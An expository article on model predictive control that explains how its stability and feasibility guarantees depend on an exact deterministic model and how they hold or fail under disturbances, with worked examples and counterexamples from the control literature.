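# Controlling a stochastic system with a deterministic model: what happens to stability and safety guarantees

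## How a controller with a deterministic model earns its guarantees

Model predictive control (MPC) steers a physical system by repeated optimisation. A computer uses a mathematical model of the system to predict where different courses of action would lead over a short period. It picks the course that best meets a chosen objective within the system's limits, carries out only the first move, then takes a fresh measurement and repeats the process. A. I. Propoi described the idea in 1963. According to *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013), it had little effect until the 1970s, when computers became fast enough and chemical plants adopted it. Theory for linear systems followed in the 1980s and for nonlinear systems in the 1990s. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2015) cites a 2005 survey that counted more than 9,000 industrial applications in Germany.

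The method is appealing partly because it comes with proofs. If the plant (the real system, not the model) behaves exactly as the model predicts, a well-designed controller always finds a next move, never breaks a limit and brings the plant to its target. Real plants do not behave exactly as predicted, so it matters where the proofs use this assumption and how much depends on it.

### The control loop

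Two quantities describe the plant at each time step. The state x is the list of numbers that fixes its present condition, such as the temperatures and levels in a reactor. The input u is what the controller can set, such as a valve position. The nominal model is a rule f without any randomness that gives the next state, written x+, from the present one:

x+ = f(x, u)

In the simplest case, the plant follows x+ = f(x, u) + w, where the disturbance w is the difference between the actual next state and the model's prediction. Nominal MPC plans as if w were zero at every step. With the target at x = 0, the loop runs as follows.

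1. Measure the present state x.
2. Find the N inputs u(0), …, u(N−1) with the lowest predicted cost. The predicted states start at z(0) = x and follow the model, z(k+1) = f(z(k), u(k)). All inputs and predicted states must respect their limits, and the last state z(N) must lie in a terminal set Xf. The cost is ℓ(z(0), u(0)) + … + ℓ(z(N−1), u(N−1)) + Vf(z(N)).
3. Apply u(0) to the plant and discard the rest of the plan.
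4. At the next time step, return to 1.

The number N is the horizon. The stage cost ℓ penalizes distance from the target and control effort at each step, and the terminal cost Vf accounts for everything beyond the horizon.

MPC optimises a fixed list of moves instead of a policy, which is a rule that gives a move for each state that might arise. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl (2020) explain in *Model Predictive Control*, the standard textbook, that for a deterministic system the first move of the best list is the move that the best policy prescribes at the current state. MPC thus yields, one state at a time, a policy that would usually be intractable to compute in full. This equivalence fails when the future is uncertain, and a policy is then preferable because it can respond to surprises.

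Step 4 still supplies feedback, which helps a lot even when the model ignores disturbances. The textbook uses the example x+ = x + u + w, with w between −1 and 1, starting from x = 1. If the controller commits to three inputs in advance, the two extreme disturbance sequences leave the plant at points 6 apart. If it instead applies three feedback laws computed from the same disturbance-free model, the endpoints are 3.4 apart. Over a longer horizon of N steps, the first gap grows as 2N, while the second settles at 3.24.

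### Three guarantees and the terminal conditions behind them

Recursive feasibility means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it has one at every later step. Constraint satisfaction means the plant's states and inputs stay within their limits. Asymptotic stability means the state converges to the target, and a state that starts close to the target stays close.

Optimisation alone delivers none of these. A plan of N steps takes no account of step N+1. It may lead cheaply to a place from which no admissible move exists, or it may put off the expensive part of the journey every time the controller replans. The standard remedy is to choose Vf and Xf together. For every state x in the terminal set there must be an admissible input κ(x), the terminal control law, with two properties:

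- the next state f(x, κ(x)) again lies in Xf;
- Vf(f(x, κ(x))) ≤ Vf(x) − ℓ(x, κ(x)).

The second condition requires the terminal cost to fall by at least the stage cost, so Vf is never less than the true cost of going from x to the target under κ. Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, remarks that understanding this requirement "created a big research challenge" for nonlinear MPC. Chen and Allgower (1998) gave an early design that combined a terminal cost with a terminal region. With this design, the plant reaches the target from any starting state for which the optimisation has a solution. According to Grüne, a 2000 survey by Mayne and colleagues was probably the first to state the conditions systematically.

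For linear models with quadratic costs, Vf and κ can come from the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), the best control law when the horizon is infinite and all limits are ignored. Vf is the LQR's cost, and κ is its control law. The terminal set is then the largest set of states from which κ respects all limits forever.

Stability proofs also need a Lyapunov function, a positive function of the state that falls at every step, as the stored energy of a mechanical system does under friction. More exactly, V is a Lyapunov function if α1(|x|) ≤ V(x) ≤ α2(|x|) and V(x+) ≤ V(x) − α3(|x|), where each α is continuous, zero at zero, strictly increasing and unbounded. If such a function exists, the target is asymptotically stable. In MPC, one candidate is the optimal cost V(x), which the optimiser already computes at each step.

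### The shifted-plan proof

Suppose the optimiser has just solved the problem at state x. It has found the inputs u(0), …, u(N−1), the predicted states z(1), …, z(N) and the optimal cost V(x). The controller applies u(0). Now drop that first move from the plan, keep the others, and append one move from the terminal control law:

u(1), …, u(N−1), κ(z(N))

From z(1), this shifted plan follows the old prediction to z(N), which lies in the terminal set. It then takes one more step, which also ends in the terminal set by the first terminal condition. The plan satisfies every constraint, so the optimisation has a solution at z(1). Recursive feasibility requires a solution at the plant's next state, x+, so the proof must assume that x+ = z(1). This is the first use of the assumption that the next state equals the predicted state.

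The second guarantee is constraint satisfaction. The optimiser checked z(1) against the state limits, but that check applies to the plant only if the plant reaches z(1). The guarantee for input limits is stronger. The controller applies only allowed inputs, so these limits hold under any disturbance as long as the optimisation has a solution.

Next compare costs. The old plan included ℓ(x, u(0)), which the shifted plan does not. At the far end the shifted plan pays for one extra stage and a new terminal state in place of the old one. Everything in between cancels:

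cost of shifted plan = V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)) + [ℓ(z(N), κ(z(N))) + Vf(f(z(N), κ(z(N)))) − Vf(z(N))]

The second terminal condition makes the bracket zero or negative. The optimiser can do no worse at z(1) than the shifted plan, so

V(z(1)) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0))

Up to this point the inequality concerns the model alone. The third use of the assumption turns it into a statement about the plant, by putting x+ in the place of z(1):

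V(x+) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0))

The optimal cost V falls by at least the stage cost at each step, and the stage cost is positive everywhere except at the target. If V also has upper and lower bounds, which hold under mild conditions, it is a Lyapunov function and the plant converges to the target. This argument requires the prediction to be correct at every step. The terminal control law must exist so that a shifted plan is available for comparison, but it never has to be applied to the plant.

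Grüne assumes implicitly that the model is exact, by defining the next closed-loop state as the first predicted state. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl state this assumption explicitly, and also assume that the optimiser finds the global optimum. They warn that under uncertainty the state may leave the region where the optimisation problem has a solution, and that instability may follow.

Grüne describes proofs for controllers that have neither a terminal cost nor a terminal set. They show only that V(x+) ≤ V(x) − αℓ(x, u(0)) for some α between 0 and 1, which is enough for stability. The factor α is positive if the horizon is long enough and the optimal cost never exceeds a fixed multiple of the smallest possible stage cost. These proofs still assume that the next state is the predicted one, because V(x+) is the optimal cost at the predicted state.

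### A worked example

One example is a plant with one state and one input, such as a storage tank whose level changes by the amount pumped in or out. The model is x+ = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the stage cost is ½(x² + u²) and the horizon is 2. LQR gives the terminal law κ(x) = −0.618x and the terminal cost 0.809x². The law respects the input limit as long as 0.618|x| ≤ 1, so the terminal set is |x| ≤ 1.618. The feasible set is |x| ≤ 3.618, the states from which two moves of size at most 1 can reach the terminal set.

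Solving the optimisation by hand gives u = −0.618x until the input saturates at |x| = 1.618, and a full-size move towards the target beyond that. Started at x = 3, with no disturbance, the loop runs like this:

| Step | State x | Input u | Stage cost | Optimal cost V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | −1 | 5.000 | 8.309 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 2.500 | 3.309 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.618 | 0.691 | 0.809 |
| 3 | 0.382 | −0.236 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
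| 4 | 0.146 | −0.090 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

At x = 3 the optimal plan is (−1, −1), with predicted states 2 and 1. Shifting it and appending κ(1) = −0.618 gives (−1, −0.618), which is the optimal plan at x = 2. In every row the optimal cost falls by exactly the stage cost. At x = 1, it drops by 0.691, from 0.809 to 0.118. The proof shows only that the cost falls by at least the stage cost. The two are equal here because the LQR terminal cost is the exact remaining cost inside the terminal set, which makes the bracket in the proof zero.

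Suppose a disturbance w acts at x = 1, where the model predicts a next state of 0.382. If w = 0.5, the plant lands at 0.882, where the optimal cost is 0.629, so the cost falls by 0.180 instead of the predicted 0.691. If w = 0.8, the plant lands at 1.182 and the cost rises to 1.130. *Beyond inherent robustness* (Kuntz and Rawlings, 2024) gives the general form as an inequality that adds an error term to the guaranteed fall. This term is the cost of the shifted plan from the actual next state minus its cost from the predicted one. The stage cost is large enough to absorb a modest error far from the target, but it is nearly zero close to the target, where even a small additive disturbance outweighs it. A plant with persistent disturbances therefore cannot be expected to converge to a point.

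A disturbance can also make the optimisation infeasible. At x = 3.5 the model predicts 2.5, but a disturbance of 1.2 leaves the plant at 3.7. Two moves of size 1 can bring it only to 1.7, just outside the terminal set. The optimisation then has no solution, so the controller as specified has no next input. Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl therefore advise designers to use soft state constraints (limits that the optimiser may exceed at a penalty) where they can, or at least to switch to them whenever the problem with hard constraints has no solution.

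### Three ways for a model to be wrong

An additive disturbance w, such as rain falling into an open tank, changes the level according to x+ = x + u + w. It acts whatever the controller does, even when the plant is at the target and u = 0. Under the law u = −0.618x, a constant w = 0.3 holds the level at 0.485, where the controller's correction balances the inflow.

A parameter error is a lasting mistake in the model. Kuntz and Rawlings study x+ = x + (1 + θ)u, where the controller assumes θ = 0 but the true pump is stronger or weaker. The prediction error is θu, which vanishes as the plant nears the target and the input goes to zero, so the plant can still converge exactly despite the wrong model. Their controller is nearly the same as the one above, but its terminal cost of ½x² gives a gain of 0.6 instead of 0.618. It converges for every θ between −1 and 7/3. Above 7/3, each correction overshoots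 by more than the last error, until saturation limits the swings and the level oscillates without settling. Below −1, the pump works in reverse and the level moves further and further from the target. The same calculation for a gain of 0.618 gives a range from −1 to 2.236.

A parameter error is more harmful if it shifts the plant's equilibrium, as an unmodelled leak would. The error then persists at the target and acts like a constant additive disturbance.

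Multiplicative noise scales with the input or the state. Suppose the command to the pump travels over a radio link that loses some packets, so that x+ = x + bu, where b is 1 when the packet arrives and 0 when it does not. A designer might replace b with its average. If four in five packets arrive, the model becomes x+ = x + 0.8u. This deterministic model predicts the wrong next state whenever u is nonzero. From x = 1 with u = −0.618, it predicts 0.506, but the plant either goes to 0.382 or stays at 1.

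*When expectation fails* (Trodden and Li, 2026) analyses the common shortcut of averaging over random input losses in linear systems. The averaged problem admits the usual terminal conditions and yields a stability guarantee in expectation, but that guarantee does not necessarily hold for the plant's actual behaviour. The paper compares the averaged controller with a certainty-equivalent one, which treats an uncertain quantity as known, here by assuming that every input gets through. In some situations, the averaged controller certifies feasibility and then fails with probability one, while the certainty-equivalent controller has a positive probability of remaining feasible forever.

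Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl add two more sources of error: imperfect state measurements and dynamics left out of the model. All of these can occur together in the same application.

### Noise with and without a bound

A disturbance is bounded if its size never exceeds a fixed number. Suppose the tank's disturbance satisfies |w| ≤ 1. When |x| is above 1.618, the full-size input cancels the worst disturbance, so |x| cannot grow. Once |x| is at most 1.618, it stays there, because 0.382 × 1.618 + 1 = 1.618. A tank that starts with |x| ≤ 3.618 therefore never leaves the feasible set, even though the controller plans as if there were no disturbance. A designer who knows a bound can also build a margin into the plan, for example by planning against limits stricter than the real ones.

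Gaussian noise, the usual choice in statistics, has no bound. Large values are rare, but at every step the noise has a positive probability of exceeding any given size. A single disturbance above 6.24 pushes the tank out of the feasible set from any point in that set. According to the textbook, no design can guarantee the usual limits for every disturbance sequence when disturbances are unbounded, so the designer must settle for meeting them on average or with a stated probability.

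Whether to treat disturbances as bounded or unbounded is partly a matter of judgement. Physical quantities rarely have infinite range, but a bound that covers every conceivable event may be too large to be useful, and disturbances may exceed a tighter one. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) avoids the choice by using no bound in its design. The aim is desirable behaviour whether the disturbances are vanishingly small or extremely large, which requires a notion of stability that covers the whole range.

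### Input-to-state stability

That notion is input-to-state stability. The "input" in the name is the disturbance, not the control input u. In words, the influence of the starting point dies away, and the state ends within a distance of the target that shrinks to zero with the size of the disturbance. Rawlings (2022), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, gives the definition as a formula. There must be functions β and σ such that, for every starting state, every bounded disturbance sequence and every step k,

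|x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + σ(max |w(j)| over j = 0, …, k−1)

The function β increases with the starting distance and falls towards zero as k grows. The function σ is continuous, zero at zero, and strictly increasing. When w = 0, the second term vanishes and the formula reduces to asymptotic stability. If the disturbance fades over time, the state converges to the target.

In the tank example both functions can be written down. Start with |x(0)| ≤ 1.618 and let |w| ≤ 1, so that the input never saturates. Each step multiplies the state by 0.382 and adds a disturbance, and summing the geometric series gives

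|x(k)| ≤ 0.382^k |x(0)| + 1.618 max |w(j)|

If the disturbance is at most 0.1, the level eventually stays within about 0.16 of the target. With |w| ≤ 1, the extreme trajectories settle 2 × 1.618 = 3.24 apart, as the textbook reports for long horizons.

The restriction on the starting state and the disturbance is typical. With constraints, the controller is defined only where its optimisation has a solution, so a bound on the state is of little use unless the state stays in that region. Rawlings therefore requires the inequality to hold inside a robustly invariant set, which the state cannot leave under any disturbance up to some size δ. The tank could start at 3 in such a set and still recover from disturbances of up to 0.9. At exactly w = 1, it would stay at 3 for ever because the saturated input only just cancels the disturbance.

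Recent work separates nominal stability from robustness to disturbances and model error. *Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2026) proves stability only for the nominal system, which has no noise, disturbances or parameter uncertainty. A separate theorem gives an inequality similar to input-to-state stability, with added terms for prediction errors and for changes in the parameter estimate. This theorem needs its own proof because it does not follow from nominal stability. Some controllers pass every step of the nominal argument but can lose stability under arbitrarily small disturbances.

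## Counterexamples: stability lost to arbitrarily small disturbances

Every control system fails if the disturbance is large enough. Rawlings gives the example of the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant. But small disturbances act on every real system all the time, so a controller that cannot tolerate them is useless in practice. A proof of nominal stability does not cover them if even one system satisfies all of the proof's assumptions and still fails under arbitrarily small disturbances.

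These counterexamples establish that any guarantee of robustness needs a further assumption. They don't show how often real plants fail this way, because theorists build the systems to fail, usually with the simplest equations that will do.

*Model Predictive Control* defines a controller as robustly stable if, for any bounded starting region and any tolerance ε > 0, there is a disturbance size δ > 0 such that |x(k)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, k) + ε at every step, for every start in the region and every disturbance up to size δ. As before, β is a function that decays to zero with time. A controller has zero robustness if, for some region and tolerance, no positive δ satisfies this condition.

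### A stable controller with zero robustness

The textbook takes its main example from a 2004 paper by the control theorist Andrew Teel. The plant has two state variables and one input, with |u| ≤ 1:

x1+ = x1(1 − u)

x2+ = |x|u

Here |x| is the distance from the target, √(x1² + x2²). Both right-hand sides are continuous. The horizon is two moves, and the terminal set contains only the target.

If x1 is not zero, no single move reaches the target, so the plant is still away from it after the first move. The second move must then be 0, because any other value would leave x2 nonzero. A move of 0 does not change x1, so the first move must bring x1 to zero, which only u = 1 does. The plan (1, 0) is therefore the only admissible one, and it is optimal whatever the stage cost. If x1 is zero, u = 0 takes the plant to the target in one move. The control law is therefore u = 1 when x1 ≠ 0 and u =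 0 when x1 = 0.

From any starting state, the undisturbed plant reaches the target in at most two moves. The shifted-plan proof also works. With the stage cost |x|² and no terminal cost, the optimal cost is |x|² on the line x1 = 0 and 2|x|² elsewhere. The optimal cost is a Lyapunov function because it lies between |x|² and 2|x|² and falls by the stage cost at each move.

Now add a disturbance of 0.01 to both state variables at every step.

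| Step | State, undisturbed | Optimal cost | State, disturbed | Optimal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 4 | (1, 1) | 4 |
| 1 | (0, 1.414) | 2 | (0.01, 1.424) | 4.06 |
| 2 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.01, 1.434) | 4.11 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0.01, 1.444) | 4.17 |

At step 1 the disturbance leaves x1 at 0.01 instead of 0. The controller applies u = 1, as it does for every nonzero x1, which sets x1 to zero and x2 to the state's full distance from the target. The next disturbance then makes x1 nonzero again. After 100 steps x2 has grown to about 2.42. A smaller disturbance slows the growth, but the textbook shows that x2 still tends to infinity for every δ > 0, even if the plant starts arbitrarily close to the target.

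Random disturbances can also destroy stability, not only constant or malicious ones. If the noise (w1, w2) has a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian, then with probability one x1 is never exactly zero and the controller always applies u = 1. The next state is then (w1, |x| + w2). If each noise component has mean zero and variance s², and is independent of the current state, the expected squared distance from the target grows by 2s² at every step. With s = 0.01 and a start at (1, 1), it doubles from 2 to 4 in 10,000 steps. Nominal stability therefore does not imply stability in expectation either, however small the variance.

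The nominal proof fails because the shifted plan may no longer reach the terminal set. At the predicted state (0, 1.414), the shifted plan is (0, 0), which ends at the target. At the actual state (0.01, 1.424), the same moves leave x1 at 0.01, so the state misses the terminal set, which is a single point. The optimiser must use the plan (1, 0) instead, whose objective value is about twice as large. In the tank of the previous section, a large disturbance left the controller without an admissible plan. Here the optimiser finds a solution at every state, so an operator would see the controller solve its problem at every step without making progress.

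### Where the jump comes from

In Teel's example, the optimal cost jumps from x2² on the line x1 = 0 to nearly 2x2² just off it, and the control law jumps from 0 to 1. These jumps destroy stability because the controller steers every state exactly onto the line, where even the smallest disturbances in x1 repeatedly push the state off it.

Teel also published a test for this kind of fragility. It enlarges the closed-loop system so that, wherever the original is discontinuous, the next state can be any of the values to which neighbouring states lead. Stability is robust if and only if the target is still asymptotically stable for the enlarged system. The example fails this test because, on the line x1 = 0, the enlarged system can either go to the target or stay where it is, so one of its trajectories stays at (0, √2) forever.

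A horizon of three moves removes the jump. The controller can now use its first move to shrink both variables, because it still has two moves left to finish the journey. With the same stage cost, the optimal cost becomes

|x|² + 2x1²|x|² / (x1² + |x|²)

which is continuous everywhere if it is set to zero at the target. From (1, 1) the first move is 1/3 instead of 1. Without disturbances, each step reduces the distance from the target by a factor of at least √2, provided the optimiser chooses the smaller first move when two plans tie. Under disturbances of size δ, the state ends within about 3.4δ of the target. One extra step of prediction thus turns a controller with zero robustness into one that is input-to-state stable.

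*Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (Grimm, Messina and colleagues, 2003) identifies two settings in which arbitrarily small disturbances can destroy stability. The first combines a terminal constraint with a short horizon, as in Teel's example, and the second constrains the state before the end of the horizon. In the paper's examples, the disturbances keep the plant far from the target yet strictly inside the region where the optimisation has a solution. The paper also shows that zero robustness requires the optimal cost and the control law to be discontinuous somewhere in the interior of that region. Zero robustness does not occur for linear systems with convex constraint sets. Kuntz and Rawlings credit the follow-up paper, *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004), with proving that a continuous optimal cost is sufficient for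 robustness.

A state constraint can cause a jump because it removes plans abruptly. For example, if a vehicle's best route just clears an obstacle, a gust that moves the vehicle slightly may make that route cross the forbidden region. The optimiser must then switch to a route with a much worse objective value. With a soft constraint, that value would change gradually. In *Discrete Time Receding Horizon Optimal Control*, Teel reports that certain state constraints let arbitrarily small disturbances keep the plant a fixed distance from its target, and that some of these problems can be reformulated to guarantee robust stability.

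### Indecision between two routes

Even without hard constraints, a control law that switches between alternatives can have a small robustness margin. *Hybrid MPC* (Tuna, Sanfelice and colleagues) studies errors in the measured state when a vehicle can go to either of two targets or pass an obstacle on either side.

In a one-dimensional version, a vehicle moves at most 0.1 per step toward the nearer of two targets, at −1 and +1. It starts at 0.05, but a measurement error of −0.06 makes it appear to be at −0.01, so the controller moves it left to −0.05. An error of +0.06 then makes it appear to be at 0.01, and the controller moves it back to 0.05. If the errors keep alternating this way, the vehicle moves back and forth forever.

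The controller has some robustness, because errors below 0.05 could not sustain the cycle. But the margin shrinks as the steps get shorter. If the controller samples ten times as often and moves 0.01 each time, errors of 0.006 are enough to sustain the cycle. Tuna and colleagues prove that the margin shrinks in this way for every feedback law that stabilises both targets and depends only on the current measured state. In the obstacle problem, the errors can hold the vehicle on the wrong side of the obstacle or make it crash. But with a single target and no obstacle, a simple feedback law brings the vehicle to within a distance of the target proportional to the measurement error, however short the steps.

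One remedy is to carry out several moves before measuring again, which takes the vehicle well away from the dividing line but delays its response to real changes. Tuna and colleagues propose a compromise in which the controller stores its earlier plan and switches to a new one only if the new plan's objective value is lower by a set factor.

### A jump that does no harm

A discontinuity is necessary for zero robustness, but it is not sufficient. The standard demonstration is a system that had appeared in the literature by 1995:

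x1+ = x1 + u

x2+ = x2 + u³

Only a discontinuous control law can stabilise the system x1⁺ = x1 + u, x2⁺ = x2 + u³. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) analyses a controller for it with the stage cost |x|² + u², a horizon of three moves, the target as its terminal set and no other constraints. Three moves are enough to reach the target from any point (x1, x2) in the plane. The moves must add up to −x1 and their cubes to −x2.

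From the state (3, 3), three moves of −1 satisfy both conditions and lead through (2, 2) and (1, 1) to the target, at a total cost of 31. If x2 is slightly lower, at 2.99, neither these moves nor any plan close to them satisfies both conditions. The remaining plans all begin with a much larger move, which takes x2 far from the target, and each costs more than 600. The same happens everywhere on the curve x2 = x1³/9 except at the target. Three equal moves of −x1/3 are optimal on the curve, but this solution disappears just beyond it.

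Allan and Rawlings proved that the controller is robust despite this jump. The first move of any plan must take the undisturbed plant to a state from which it can reach the target in two more moves. For positive x1, this is possible only if x2 ≥ x1³/4, and the jump lies below that region, on the curve x2 = x1³/9. The controller therefore always steers toward a region that does not touch the jump. From (3, 3) it steers toward (2, 2), and the geometric bound in the proof implies that a disturbance smaller than 0.54 cannot carry the plant from there to the curve.

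The gap narrows towards the target, so near the target even a tiny disturbance can push the state across the curve. But the optimal cost approaches zero at the target on both sides of the curve, so a crossing there raises the cost only slightly and the controller recovers. By the resulting theorem, for every starting region on which the optimal cost stays below a chosen level, there is a disturbance size below which the controller is input-to-state stable.

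In Teel's example, by comparison, the states from which one more move can reach the target form the line x1 = 0, and the optimal cost jumps on that same line. Robustness therefore depends on where the controller sends the plant relative to the jump. This is consistent with the textbook's theorem that stability is robust if and only if some continuous Lyapunov function exists, since one may exist even when the optimal cost, which is one candidate, is discontinuous. The distinction is hard for a designer to use because, as Allan and Rawlings note, the set of states the controller aims at is always available as a candidate for their theorem, but it is difficult to verify that the optimal cost is continuous there.

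### Small margins without any jump

Linear control can also be fragile, even with no discontinuity. If the controller measures the whole state, a continuous-time LQR with one input remains stable for any true input gain above half the assumed value. Sensors on most plants measure only part of the state, so linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control uses a Kalman filter to estimate the full state from the measurements and the model, then feeds this estimate to the LQR law. This combination is optimal for a linear system with Gaussian noise, but in 1978 John Doyle showed by counterexample that it has no such guaranteed margin.

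Doyle's plant has two states, one input and one measurement. The filter assumes an input gain of 1, but the true gain is m. Two design numbers determine the controller: the weight q on the state in the cost, and the assumed intensity σ of the noise acting on the plant. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ), the closed loop is unstable whenever

m > 1 + 1/(df)

For q = σ = 1, the loop becomes unstable when the gain is 5.6% above the assumed value, and for q = σ = 10,000 this limit falls to about 0.01%. A heavier state weight and a larger assumed noise both reduce the margin in this example, although designers had often treated them as ways to make a loop less sensitive to errors.

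This failure is weaker than Teel's. As Kuntz and Rawlings point out, every LQG design tolerates some error. But no fixed percentage holds for all designs, so engineers have to check the margin of each one. The result also applies to MPC. With a linear model and the LQR cost as terminal cost, MPC coincides with LQR near the target, where no limit is active. If a Kalman filter supplies the state, the loop there is an LQG loop, and its margin depends on the particular design.

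### Tolerance without convergence

A controller can also be robust and still fail to reach its target under a constant model error. In the tank with an uncertain pump, the level converged exactly because the prediction error θu vanished along with the input. It is tempting to conclude that convergence survives a small enough error whenever the target remains an equilibrium. Kuntz and Rawlings disprove this with the plant

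x+ = σ(x + (1 + θ)u), where σ(y) = √y for y ≥ 0 and −√|y| for y < 0

The controller assumes θ = 0. It has a horizon of one move, the stage cost x² + u², the terminal cost 4x² and the limits |u| ≤ 1 and |x(1)| ≤ 1. For |x| ≤ 1 the optimal move is u = −x, which would bring an exactly modelled plant to the target in one step. With a wrong model, the distance instead follows

|x+| = √(|θ||x|)

With θ = 0.01 and a start at x = 1, the plant's distance from the target falls to 0.1, 0.032, 0.018 and 0.013, and approaches 0.01. From x = 0.0001, it rises to 0.001, 0.0032, 0.0056 and 0.0075, and approaches the same value. Unless the plant starts exactly at the target, its distance from the target approaches |θ|. Since θ is positive here, the plant overshoots the target at every step.

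The practical loss is mild because the remaining distance to the target is no larger than the model error. Kuntz and Rawlings prove that the controller is input-to-state stable for |θ| ≤ 3 from any start with |x| ≤ 2. But it lacks what they call strong stability, which means convergence to the target itself despite the mismatch.

Stability is lost here because the square root has infinite slope at zero. The optimal cost is continuous and equals 2x² near the target. With a correct model, the cost would fall by 2x² in one step, but the model error adds 2|θ||x|. Once |x| is smaller than |θ|, the added term is larger and the cost rises, however small θ is. This cannot happen with smooth dynamics and quadratic costs, because the added term then also shrinks with the square of the distance.

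## Stability proofs for the unmodified controller

Teel's controller fails because its terminal set is a single point, which the shifted plan misses after even the smallest disturbance. Most designs use a terminal set with some width, and theorists have proved that nominal MPC then tolerates small disturbances even though its optimiser does not account for them. They call this inherent robustness because it comes from feedback alone.

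### How the conditions weakened

Kuntz and Rawlings trace the first sufficient condition to De Nicolao and colleagues (1996) and Scokaert and colleagues (1997), who required a continuous control law. If the model and the law are both continuous, a small deviation from the predicted state leads to a small deviation in the next state. The condition is awkward to use because the law is the output of an optimisation, and the designer rarely has a formula for it.

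In 2004 Grimm and colleagues replaced it with a continuous optimal cost. If V is continuous, a disturbance can raise the cost at the next state by at most some amount r(|w|), which shrinks to zero with the disturbance. The nominal inequality then becomes

V(x+) ≤ V(x) − ℓ(x, u(0)) + r(|w|)

V can still rise when the state is close to the target, but only to a level that depends on the size of the disturbance. McAllister (2022) notes in *The stochastic robustness of model predictive control and closed-loop scheduling* that a function with this property and the usual upper and lower bounds exists if and only if the closed loop is input-to-state stable. All the later proofs therefore try to establish this inequality.

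*Inherently robust suboptimal nonlinear MPC* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011) gives two results. The first allows hard state constraints but assumes that if the state moves slightly, any plan that was admissible can be made admissible again by changing it slightly. This assumption holds for linear systems with linear inequality constraints, but fails for a vehicle whose route just clears an obstacle.

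Their second result drops the state and terminal constraints and instead multiplies the terminal cost by a factor β. Suppose the terminal set contains the states with Vf(x) ≤ τ, and the designer wants to allow plans with a total cost of up to C. With β = C/τ, any such plan satisfies βVf(z(N)) ≤ C, so Vf(z(N)) ≤ τ and the plan ends in the terminal set without an explicit constraint. The drawback is that a larger starting region needs a larger terminal penalty.

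Yu and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that both sets of assumptions still imply a continuous optimal cost. They also proved robustness without requiring that continuity when the controller has no state constraints and its terminal set comes from the LQR of the linearised plant. *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC* (Allan, Bates and colleagues, 2016) extended this result to a wider class of terminal sets.

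### The theorem

Allan and colleagues require the following:

- The model f, the stage cost ℓ and the terminal cost Vf are continuous.
- The inputs have hard limits and the states have none.
- The terminal set is a level set of the terminal cost: it contains exactly the states with Vf(x) ≤ τ, for some τ > 0.
- The terminal control law satisfies the two standard conditions.
- The stage cost grows with the size of the state and the input.

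Under these conditions, for every cost level ρ there is a δ > 0 such that if |w| ≤ δ at every step and the plant starts where V(x) ≤ ρ, the plant stays in that region, the optimisation always has a solution, and the loop is input-to-state stable.

The theorem also covers errors in the measured state, in which case w combines the disturbance on the plant with the measurement errors at the current and next steps. The true state may then lie slightly outside the feasible set, but the proof still holds because it uses the measured state, which is what the optimiser receives.

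The optimiser only has to start from the shifted plan and return a plan whose cost is no higher. It does not have to find the global optimum, which can be hard to do in the short time between samples because nonlinear problems often have many local optima. If it finds no improvement in time, the controller can use the shifted plan. Close to the target, the plan's cost must also be no higher than Vf(x), so that the inputs go to zero as the state does. The theorem also allows discrete inputs, such as a pump that is either on or off.

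### The shifted plan under a disturbance

Like the nominal proof, this proof compares costs, but it starts the shifted plan from the actual state x+ instead of the predicted state z(1). It must then show that the plan still ends in the terminal set and that its cost is only slightly higher than it would be from z(1).

The old plan may end on the edge of the terminal set, where Vf = τ. The appended move then takes the prediction strictly inside, because it lowers the terminal cost by at least the stage cost. Wherever Vf is at least τ/2, the state is at least some minimum distance from the target, so the stage cost, and therefore the decrease in Vf, has a positive lower bound. If the old plan ends where Vf is below τ/2, the appended move keeps Vf below τ/2. In both cases the shifted plan, started from z(1), ends with Vf at most τ − g, where g is a positive number that does not depend on the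 state. The end of the trajectory varies continuously with the disturbance, so a small enough disturbance changes Vf there by less than g, and the plan remains admissible.

A similar argument bounds the cost. The optimal cost may be discontinuous, but the cost of a fixed input sequence is a finite sum of continuous functions of the starting state. The cost of the shifted plan is therefore at most r(|w|) higher from x+ than from z(1). The optimal cost is no higher than the cost of this plan, which gives the inequality above without assuming that V is continuous.

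The proof splits the region V(x) ≤ ρ in the same way to show that the plant stays inside it. Where V is above ρ/2, the stage cost outweighs a small disturbance, so V falls. Where V is below ρ/2, a small disturbance cannot raise it above ρ in one step.

In the running tank example, the terminal set |x| ≤ 1.618 is a level set of the terminal cost 0.809x². The appended move multiplies the last predicted level by 0.382, so the shifted plan ends within 0.618 of the target, leaving a slack of exactly 1 inside the terminal set. A disturbance w moves the whole predicted trajectory by w, so the plan stays admissible for |w| ≤ 1.

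Here δ is 1, the same as the input limit, and no larger value would work. The pump cannot fully offset a constant disturbance of 1.1, so a tank that starts at its target leaves the feasible set after 23 steps.

### An example with a jump in the optimal cost

Allan and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a system whose optimal cost does jump:

x+ = x(5u + 1/(1 + (x − 1)²)), with 0 ≤ u ≤ 1

For positive states, the input can only push the state up. With u = 0 the state falls, except at x = 1, where it stays. A plant that starts at 2 would therefore drift down to 1 and get stuck. To reach the target, the input first has to raise the state to 3.414. From there the plant drops in one step, without any input, to 0.5, the edge of the terminal set |x| ≤ 0.5.

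The controller has a two-move horizon, a stage cost of x² + 10u and a terminal cost of 10x². For positive states up to 0.655 it does nothing, and between 0.655 and 3.052 it pushes the state to exactly 3.414. At 0.655 the optimal cost jumps from 3.3 to 23.2.

Suppose a disturbance of −0.05 leaves the state at 3.364. The rest of the old plan, one step without input, now leads to 0.511, which is outside the terminal set. The shifted plan contains one more step, which brings the state to 0.412, inside the set. In Teel's example the extra step could not help, because the terminal set is a single point and has no interior.

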